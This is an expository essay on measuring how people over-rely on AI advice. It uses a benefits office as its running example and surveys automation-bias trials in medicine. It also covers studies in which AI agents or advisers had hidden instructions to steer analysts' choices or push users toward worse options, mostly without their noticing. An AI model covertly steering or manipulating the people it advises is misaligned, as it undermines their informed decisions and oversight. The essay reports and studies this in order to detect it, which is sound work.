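Some researchers compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 15 fictional breast imaging cases. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. They made two forms with opposite versions of every case, so no participant saw the same case twice and differences in case difficulty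 can't explain the results. But the difference in results between the versions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and only a no-advice version can separate them.

An evaluator can also plant a bad explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test in which clinicians saw the AI's dose beside a deliberately scrambled explanation. If caseworkers are just as confident with a scrambled explanation as with a real one, they probably aren't using it to check the advice.

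### How precise the result is

If the office tries the test on five caseworkers first, they will see 30 planted errors in total. If they accept 6, the rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%, so the office couldn't tell whether its staff accept a tenth of wrong recommendations or more than a third. If they also make 3 mistakes in 30 cases without advice, their error rate is 10 percentage points higher with advice, with an interval from about −8 to 28 points. Because that interval includes zero, the pilot can't establish that the advice did any harm.

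With all 20 caseworkers, the interval around the 20% narrows to between 14% and 28%, and the interval for the excess runs from 1 to 19 points. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because each caseworker makes several decisions. The result also depends on which 12 claims the office chose, so a larger test should add new claims as well as new caseworkers.

The test is too imprecise to judge individuals because each person sees only a few planted errors. A caseworker who accepts one of six has an acceptance rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 56%.

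### Experiments that compared wrong advice with right advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, followed by the share of cases in which Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' 20 radiology residents recommended the right next step:

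| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents late in training | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had no arm in which radiologists read the mammograms without AI suggestions. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have rated fewer of them correctly even without the suggestions. Difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the 60-point gap, but the experiment can't show how much it does explain.

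Experience helped in both experiments. It protected the advanced residents almost completely, while very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the 12 mammograms wrong. The residents were reading written descriptions, where a contradiction may be easier to notice than in an image. They also saw wrong advice in half of the cases, and many evidently noticed a problem, since their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 4 out of 5 when it was right to 2 when it was wrong. The early-stage residents were less suspicious than the advanced ones and followed the wrong advice much more often.

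*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use their usual references and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

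Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the faulty advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These scores cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received correct advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

This trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether physicians given faulty recommendations did worse than they would have alone. Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether AI training reduces the problem, only that it doesn't remove it.

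### Experiments with an unaided comparison

Some experiments do measure unaided performance. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, they saw two cases without AI as a baseline. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points from this baseline with a standard AI model and its explanations, and fell 11.3 points with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

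An AI's failure to flag a problem can do as much damage as a false warning. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers also looked less at these cancers, so they probably missed many of them before weighing the evidence. The study was small, but comparing results with and without AI accounts for the cancers that readers would have missed anyway.

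People also defer to wrong advice from other people. The same review cites an experiment in which physicians' accuracy fell by similar amounts whether identical wrong advice was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A benefits office could add a test arm in which the planted error appears to come from a colleague. If caseworkers follow that advice just as often, warning them about AI in particular would not address their broader tendency to defer to wrong advice.

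*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

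In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when nothing depended on accuracy, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In the one experiment where people rated their confidence, the average rating was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

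Most tests of overreliance would miss the first of these effects, because they force people to choose an answer. Caseworkers can usually ask the claimant for another document or refer the file to a specialist, so the office's test should let them do either and count how often they do. A model that makes people stop asking questions could cause harm even if it rarely makes them reverse a decision.

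### Errors that a real model made

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a working AI model's own errors. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with the model's estimate. The model made substantial errors on about half of the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of genetic test.

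In 38 of 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer by following the model. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right answer by following it. On average, though, the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth. Assistance therefore appears slightly harmful if an evaluator counts only crossings of the 25% line, but beneficial if the evaluator measures the size of the errors.

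The 7% is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes the many assessments in which the model was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the model was wrong. But people who judge the same image twice sometimes give different answers even without advice, and no group did the second round unaided, so it is unclear how many of the changes were due to the model.

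Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The model misled the experts in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could explain the difference. The evidence is stronger across all the assessments, where experts moved significantly further towards the model's estimate under time pressure. The office should therefore give caseworkers the same time limits in its test as they have on a normal day.

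### Whether high error rates exaggerate the harm

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than it would be in a usable system, which can make AI look harmful when it helps. On the office's closed claims, correct advice fixed 37 mistakes over 870 claims and wrong advice added 27 over 130, for a net gain of 10 correct decisions. In a test with wrong advice on 300 of 1,000 claims, the same behaviour would fix about 30 mistakes and add about 62, so the office would appear to lose about 32 correct decisions by using the model.

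The remedy is to report the effects of right and wrong advice separately, then weight them by the model's real error rate. But people may also check less carefully when errors are rare. They soon learn to check everything if every third claim is wrong, but may stop looking if they see only one error a month. Laboratory studies of visual search found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. A test with many errors can therefore overstate the total harm while understating how likely people are to miss any particular error.

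A deeper objection is that it may be sensible to follow a model that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was almost always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a right answer. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, described earlier, the experiment shows that the advice did harm but not that people were irrational to follow it.

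It is more useful for an institution to know whether people catch the errors that are worth catching. Suppose the model misreads a payslip on 2% of claims, and a ten-minute check that costs $10 in staff time would catch half of these errors. A hundred checks would then cost $1,000 and catch one error. If a wrongful grant does $1,000 of harm and a wrongful refusal does twice as much, as in the earlier example, the check breaks even on grants and prevents harm worth twice its cost on refusals. Caseworkers who skip it on grants are using their time reasonably, but this would lower their scores on a test that pooled both kinds of error.

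The office should plant errors of different severity and report the catch rate for each severity level. A missed $5 miscalculation may be harmless, but if reviewers miss half of the errors that would leave a family without money, that would undermine the main reason for keeping people in the process.

### Planting errors in live work

People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the test is most realistic when planted errors are mixed into the ordinary queue. Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection. While a screener watches X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb. After the screener responds or misses it, the software shows a message saying the threat was fictional, and the screener can look at the real bag again. Managers can measure how well screeners detect threats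 that almost never appear, and screeners get practice at finding them.

A benefits decision is hard to undo because it can trigger a payment or a refusal letter, so the safest approach is to plant wrong advice only in fictional claims or disguised copies of closed ones. The system should block all payments and letters for these files, and someone outside the test should confirm the block each day. A caseworker may telephone the claimant, so the number on the file should reach the evaluation team. The team should count a call to check the disputed fact as a good sign.

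Attaching wrong advice to a real claim would be more realistic than using a test file, but much riskier. If the office does this at all, a second person who knows the right answer has to decide the claim before anything is sent out, and the claimant shouldn't have to wait longer because of the test. Test files can also delay real claimants, because twenty files at half an hour each take ten hours that caseworkers could have spent on real claims.

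The office should tell staff that it will occasionally plant errors, without saying when. Some caseworkers will become more careful as a result, which is good for claimants but means the test no longer measures how they would behave without it. Secret tests would avoid this problem but would reduce staff trust, and a caseworker who starts to suspect planted errors everywhere may begin rejecting good advice.

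Debriefing should follow soon after each planted error. Otherwise, a caseworker who accepts wrong advice about student claims may apply the same false rule to the next real student. The office can also use the debriefing to ask which recommendations seemed suspicious and why. If people say the planted errors looked fake, the office needs more realistic ones. It can also audit a random sample of claims to find the model's real errors, then compare how often caseworkers caught those with how often they caught the planted ones.

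### Which countermeasures help

The same test can show whether a countermeasure works. The office gives the countermeasure to half of the caseworkers, then compares how often each half accepts wrong advice and how often it rejects correct advice. A countermeasure that only makes people more suspicious will lower the first rate and raise the second.

The experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues reviewed showed that asking people to decide before they see the advice can have this drawback. However, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported good results with this order. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians examined a mannequin with a monitor and a patient chart, prescribed two drugs, and then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation. In two of the six cases, the recommended dose was dangerously high or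 low.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to give the drugs automatically. Counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion raises the 83% to 92%, but this assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error. All the physicians made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, so the study can't show that this order caused the high catch rate. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and the physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time.

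A second opinion can help if its source doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

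The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also make this kind of safeguard look better than it is, because the other models had no particular reason to share an error that a researcher had written but may well share ChatGPT's real ones. Before relying on such a check, the office should run it on the 130 claims its own model got wrong and count the red lights. A human second opinion isn't necessarily better, since a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiment.

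Incentives for accuracy help somewhat. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". Among people with access to AI, the incentives raised accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17%, still far below the 27–33% that people with the same incentives reached without AI. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with AI lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, compared with less than 1 cent for those without. Larger stakes might help more. Caseworkers face different incentives, because overruling the model may require a written justification while accepting its advice takes only a click. Removing that extra work may be a cheaper incentive than a bonus.

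Explanations have mostly done little to help. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, they did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced it. The last increase was not significant. Eye-tracking may help show why explanations fail. Festor and colleagues' physicians looked at the AI screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not pay more attention to its explanations or look back at the patient's chart.

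One promising exception is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice, including its natural mistakes. According to HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, those who saw its step-by-step reasoning did best, ahead of those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five. Perhaps this is because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan, whereas a highlighted patch shows only which area influenced the AI. For a benefits claim, the equivalent would be a recommendation that includes the wage it used and the payslip page it came from, so that a caseworker can check it in seconds.

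## Tracing the model's influence when several answers are defensible

An evaluator can plant an error only where there is a right answer, but many official decisions leave room for judgement. Suppose the benefits office may backdate a late claim by up to three months if the claimant had a good reason for the delay, and one claimant missed the deadline while caring for a sick parent. Some experienced caseworkers would backdate the claim and others wouldn't, and both decisions would be within the rules.

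The reliance measures described earlier don't work on a claim like this. Neither recommendation is wrong, so following one can't count as overreliance. If five adjudicators vote 3 to 2 for backdating and the evaluator treats that as the right answer, a caseworker who follows the model's advice to refuse will count as overreliant, but wouldn't have if one of the three had voted the other way. The switch rate doesn't need a right answer, but it needs a first decision, and people may have no opinion on a question of judgement until they start working through it with the AI.

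The model's influence still matters. If the model leans towards refusing claims, many claimants will lose up to three months' money. An audit for mistakes won't find the cause, because no single refusal is a mistake.

To measure that influence, an evaluator can toss a coin to decide which of the defensible options the AI favours, then see how far people's decisions follow the coin. Suppose caseworkers decide 200 disguised copies of closed backdating claims:

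| | Caseworker backdates | Caseworker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI favours backdating (100 claims) | 70 | 30 |
| AI favours refusing (100 claims) | 40 | 60 |

effect of the AI's leaning = 70% − 40% = 30 points

The 95% interval for the effect is about ±13 points. Caseworkers agreed with the AI on 70 + 60 = 130 of the 200 claims, or 65%. Without any influence, they would have agreed with it about 50% of the time whatever their own preferences, because the coin flips were unrelated to the claims. When each option comes up equally often, the effect is twice the agreement rate minus 100%, which here is 2 × 65% − 100% = 30 points. If nobody reacts to the AI by doing the opposite, the effect is also the share of decisions that would have changed had the coin landed the other way.

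The office should use copies of claims because, with live claims, a coin toss could give two families in the same situation different amounts of money. The AI should argue honestly, and the office's own experts should consider both options acceptable.

### Anthropic's trial with professional analysts

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent keep the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates a programme's effect. The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

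They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. It was looking for a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, the participants faced five decisions with two defensible options each:

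| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
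| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Each of the first four choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so together they could easily move it across the board's threshold.

For each participant and each decision, a coin toss set which option the agent would favour. As KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

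On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's leaning therefore had an effect of 2 × 86 − 100 = 72 percentage points.

A separate coin toss decided which recommendation the agent favored, and the effect was only 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may still have had a large influence on what participants recommended, because they had already seen an estimate that depended on four choices the agent had swayed. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those four choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is uncertain because there were so few participants.

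Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could persuade people to make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate. The agent's leaning increased the share who did so by 23 percentage points, but this effect was also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration matters most when a result depends on how researchers choose to analyse the data. An effect of 72 points would show up in almost any analysis, and the weaker results stayed non-significant under the registered plan.

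Some figures from the trial favour the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But 新智元 reports that 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without AI and served as the comparison group. Six flawed analyses out of 11 give an interval from 28% to 79%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A difference between the people is a more serious possibility, since analysts who turn down an AI agent may be less skilled at coding, or less hurried, than those who accept one.

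If the figures hold up, the agent made analysts faster and more accurate, and also determined most of their judgement calls. An institution that tracked only errors and time would see the improvement but not the agent's influence on those judgements.

The trial may overstate an ordinary agent's influence, because this one was instructed to take a side. It also used a single task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience. But an agent can favour certain answers without being told to. With no assigned leaning, this one picked the same five options in 91% of runs. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that AI agents given opposing prior beliefs in their prompts often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, even without instructions to aim for a particular result.

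An agency whose analysts all use the same model could mistake the model's usual choice for a consensus among the analysts. Ten analysts' agreement to measure yield per hectare is some reason to think it the better measure if each chose it independently, but adds very little if they all took the suggestion from the same model.

### What people report about the AI's influence

Asking the analysts would not have revealed most of the agent's influence, even though they remembered most of their decisions accurately. After the task, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of the analysts guessed that the agent's position had been fixed in advance, and those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendations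 as the rest.

The gap between 77% and 15% doesn't prove that people were unaware of the influence. They were asked to justify their choices, and an analyst who finds an argument convincing will naturally give the argument and not its source. The good reasons for measuring yield per hectare are also limited in number, so some overlap would occur without any copying. Still, a manager who read those explanations would have taken them for independent reasoning.

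People fail to report influence from other sources too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

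Asking users whether advice was helpful is no better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in PNAS in September 2026. The 233 participants rated four options for a financial or emotional problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was the best under the scenario's conditions. Some advisers were neutral, and others had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Those instructions set a score of 100 for steering the user to that option, 50 for another inferior one and 0 for the best.

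The advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by about five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points on the financial problems and 20 on the emotional ones. Yet people mostly called these advisers helpful:

| Share calling the adviser helpful | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 97.5% | 87.2% |
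| Advisers with a hidden aim | 78.9% and 86.8% | 75.6% and 86.5% |

The two figures in the bottom row come from two versions of the adviser, one of which was also given established manipulation techniques. The techniques did not reliably increase the effect. Some participants said, unprompted, that they had noticed a possible ulterior motive. The choices were hypothetical, and each adviser had the participant's personality profile and at least ten turns of conversation, which is more than a model would get from a caseworker reading its recommendation on a screen. Even so, a benefits office that found 80% of its staff satisfied with the model would learn very little about which way the model was influencing their decisions.

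People also misjudge how much of the work they hand over. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while they did a data-science task with an AI agent. Before starting, participants rated themselves on a five-point scale running from full delegation to full human involvement, and two researchers later rated the sessions on the same scale. Among the 12 with less data-science expertise, seven had overstated their involvement and none had understated it. The average gap was just over a point. The eight experts were close to right on average, though five had understated their involvement. The self-ratings described participants' usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap, but only four of the 20 changed their rating after finishing it.

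### Persuasion, indifference or deference

The analysts' choices followed the coin, but there are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

The agent's arguments may have convinced people. Participants switched 60% of the time when they had already taken a side on an analytical decision and the agent disagreed. Disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. But the agent gave its view first in about three quarters of decisions, so participants had already taken a side in only a minority of them, and some may have held their view only loosely.

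Alternatively, people may not have cared which option they used. If two methods are equally good, going along with the agent saves time without making the result worse. This would explain why, on 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But it fits less well with the stakes, because these choices could decide whether the service survived.

The third explanation is that people reasonably treated the agent's preference as evidence. They were new to farming, the agent had read the data, and they had no reason to suspect that its preference was random. IT之家 reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed the effect, but 50 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

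A larger trial could separate these explanations by adding three groups, each with a different version of the advice. The table shows how often people should follow the favoured option in each group if one explanation were the whole story:

| | AI states a preference but gives no reasons | An openly random default, with no view from the AI | AI argues for an option that people know a coin chose |
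|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Less often | About half the time | As often as before |
| Indifference | As often as before | As often as before | As often as before |
| Deference | As often as before | About half the time | Less often |

The last group is the most informative because learning that a coin chose an argument doesn't make the argument any weaker, while a preference set by a coin is no evidence about which option is better. In practice the results would be a mixture, and learning about the coin might also make people suspicious of sound arguments. Asking participants beforehand how much they would mind using the other option would help, because those who say they wouldn't mind are probably indifferent.

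If the main cause is persuasion by one-sided arguments, an agent that makes the best case for both options should reduce the effect. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest this, as well as having the agent ask for the user's view before giving its own. Turner thinks analysts can get much of the benefit by giving their agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent person might choose differently. The benefits office could test one of these remedies on its backdating claims to see whether the effect falls below 30 points. If caseworkers are merely indifferent, the office might do better to write a rule for backdating, so that claimants' money doesn't depend on which option the model recommends.

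### Traces in ordinary work

An office can't run a randomized comparison every week, so it will also want to learn what it can from records of daily work. The finished product is the most obvious record, but it is misleading about the model's influence.

Ma and colleagues gave participants 30 minutes for a task that the company had used in hiring, when applicants had several days and no AI. Participants had to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using data that, as the task description pointed out, didn't record who had left. They therefore had to construct a stand-in for leaving, and the agent's usual solution was circular. For example, it might label people with few meetings as likely to leave, then use the number of meetings to predict who was likely to leave. Such a model is useless even though it scores around 90% accuracy.

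Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. Participants who left more to the agent finished more of the task but could explain less of what they submitted. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. The group with better understanding scored 62% for validity and the other group 51%, a difference that was not significant in so small a sample.

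Since the product can look finished whoever did the thinking, an evaluator needs records of how people reached it. Most case-management systems could log the following:

| Trace | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Nobody read a 12-page file in 40 seconds | That someone who took ten minutes spent them reading |
| Edits before approval | The caseworker changed the decision or the reasons | That an unedited draft went unchecked, since it may have been right |
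| Override rate by difficulty | Staff depart from the model more often on hard claims | That they were right to |
| Evidence opened | The caseworker never looked at the payslips | That a caseworker who opened them understood them |
| Wording shared with the model | The text of the letter came from the model | That the decision did |

All of these are better at showing that someone didn't check the output than that someone did. Two of Ma and colleagues' participants read the agent's output closely, one of them almost line by line, and both scored 38% for validity. One said they could not really pick out problems but would keep reading. In a follow-up exercise without AI, 70% of participants spotted an analysis that wrongly left out people who didn't use the product, but nobody spotted a paragraph explaining what a negative correlation would mean when the figures above it showed almost no correlation.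 Catching that error required comparing the text with the numbers, which a log of opened documents can't record.

Some apparent checks also leave the work to the AI. Two participants asked the agent to review its own output or had agents criticise one another. Both submitted complete work with the circular model still in it, though an office that counted review steps would have given them credit for checking.

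Override rates are more useful when the office splits them by difficulty. On the 1,000 closed claims, staff with advice overrode the model 106 times. The model's error rate was 7.5% on the 800 claims where it was confident and 35% on the 200 where it was unsure. If staff overrode 40 of the first group and 66 of the second (5% and 33%), they were concentrating on the claims where the model is wrong more often. If they overrode 85 and 21, the rate would be about 10.5% in both groups, which would suggest that they were not responding to difficulty. Displaying the model's confidence on screen makes this comparison unreliable, since staff could produce the first pattern by reading that number alone. The office could instead count a claim as hard when caseworkers who decide it without advice disagree with each other.

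Judgement calls have no error rate to compare, but the decisions of colleagues who don't see the model's advice can serve as a benchmark. Suppose caseworkers without the advice would disagree with the model on 40% of backdating claims, and those who see it override it on 15% of the same claims. The advice has then removed 25 percentage points of disagreement. Someone who saw only the 15% override rate might have taken it as a sign that caseworkers were judging independently.

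Shared wording also needs a baseline, because letters about the same rule will use the same phrases whoever writes them. The evaluator can generate the model's draft for claims that caseworkers handle without seeing it, measure how much their letters overlap with the draft, and subtract that from the overlap when caseworkers do see the draft. This measure will miss a caseworker who puts the model's reasoning into their own words. It will also wrongly count as deference the case where a caseworker decides independently and then copies the model's paragraph to save typing.

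These records lose their value if managers turn them into targets. Staff who must keep a file open for five minutes or edit the draft will leave the file open or change a comma without reviewing the case more carefully. The logs are more useful for deciding where to investigate. If staff approve backdating refusals in under a minute and almost never edit them, those refusals are the ones to test with a coin-toss experiment.

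### Comparing doctors' notes with and without a chatbot

Text comparison has been tested in one large study of real work. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups talked to a chatbot before their appointment, with or without help from staff. The chatbot took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. For the third group, the specialist got a report with only the patient's age and sex.

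Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own, and specialists valued its reports much more highly. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, which is enough time to pick up a suggested diagnosis but hardly enough to question it, so automation bias was a reasonable worry.

Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a doctor's notes came from a consultation with or without the chatbot's report. It did little better than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of chatbot cases it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.57 out of 1 (p = 0.81). The researchers also found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment when they analyzed each separately. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

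The similarity between the two sets of notes is good evidence that the chatbot didn't shift the notes as a group. If doctors had pasted in its paragraphs, or if it had pushed them all towards ordering more scans, the two sets would probably have looked different. But if the chatbot suggests the diagnoses that doctors at these hospitals commonly make, a doctor who accepted every suggestion without thinking would write notes that looked normal. The chatbot could also change one patient's diagnosis from bronchitis to asthma and another's from asthma to bronchitis, which would leave the overall mix of diagnoses the same.

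A second analysis leaves that possibility open. The chatbot's reports agreed with the doctors' notes on 65.8% of histories, 66.7% of diagnoses and 70.7% of test orders. They disagreed in only about 3% to 6% of cases, and in the rest the doctor had written nothing to compare. Where the two could be compared, they agreed more than nine times in ten. This doesn't prove that the doctors deferred to the chatbot, since a competent chatbot and a competent doctor should often agree about the same patient.

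The trial can't show how much of the agreement the reports caused, because patients in the third group never used the chatbot, so there were no reports to compare with their notes. A future trial could have every patient talk to the chatbot and withhold the report from a random half of the consultations. If notes matched the withheld reports on 60% of diagnoses and the visible ones on 67%, seeing the report would account for about 7 percentage points. The researchers could also check how sensitive their classifier is by copying chatbot sentences into a tenth of the notes from the group without reports. If the classifier still couldn't tell the groups apart, its failure to find a difference in the real notes would be much weaker evidence that those notes were alike.

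## Testing whether unaided judgment declines over time

Most of the experiments described so far followed people for a few hours or weeks. An office that uses a model for years also needs to know whether its staff can still decide claims without it. Bainbridge expected skills to fade when people stop using them. But writers now use "deskilling" for three different problems, and each needs its own test:

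| Problem | Test | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| People make less effort while AI is helping | Plant errors in the AI's advice, and have the same people decide similar cases without AI | They miss errors that they would catch alone, but do as well as ever without AI |
| New staff never learn the skill | Randomly assign new staff to train with or without AI, then test everyone without it | Those who trained with AI do worse |
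| Experienced staff lose the skill | Test people without AI before and after months of using it, alongside a group that doesn't use it | Their scores fall compared with the other group's |

The title of The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is its term for the second problem. A before-and-after test can miss this problem because trainees who use AI may still improve, but more slowly than they would have without it.

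### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts' unaided judgment declines comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so doctors still worked without it on some days.

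The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

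When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and age group, their estimate of the decline hardly changed. The odds of finding an adenoma after the AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds with the adjustment and 0.70 times without it. The later group was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which could have lowered the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so a ten-point drop in the share of older patients would have lowered the rate by about 2 points. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which would have raised the rate.

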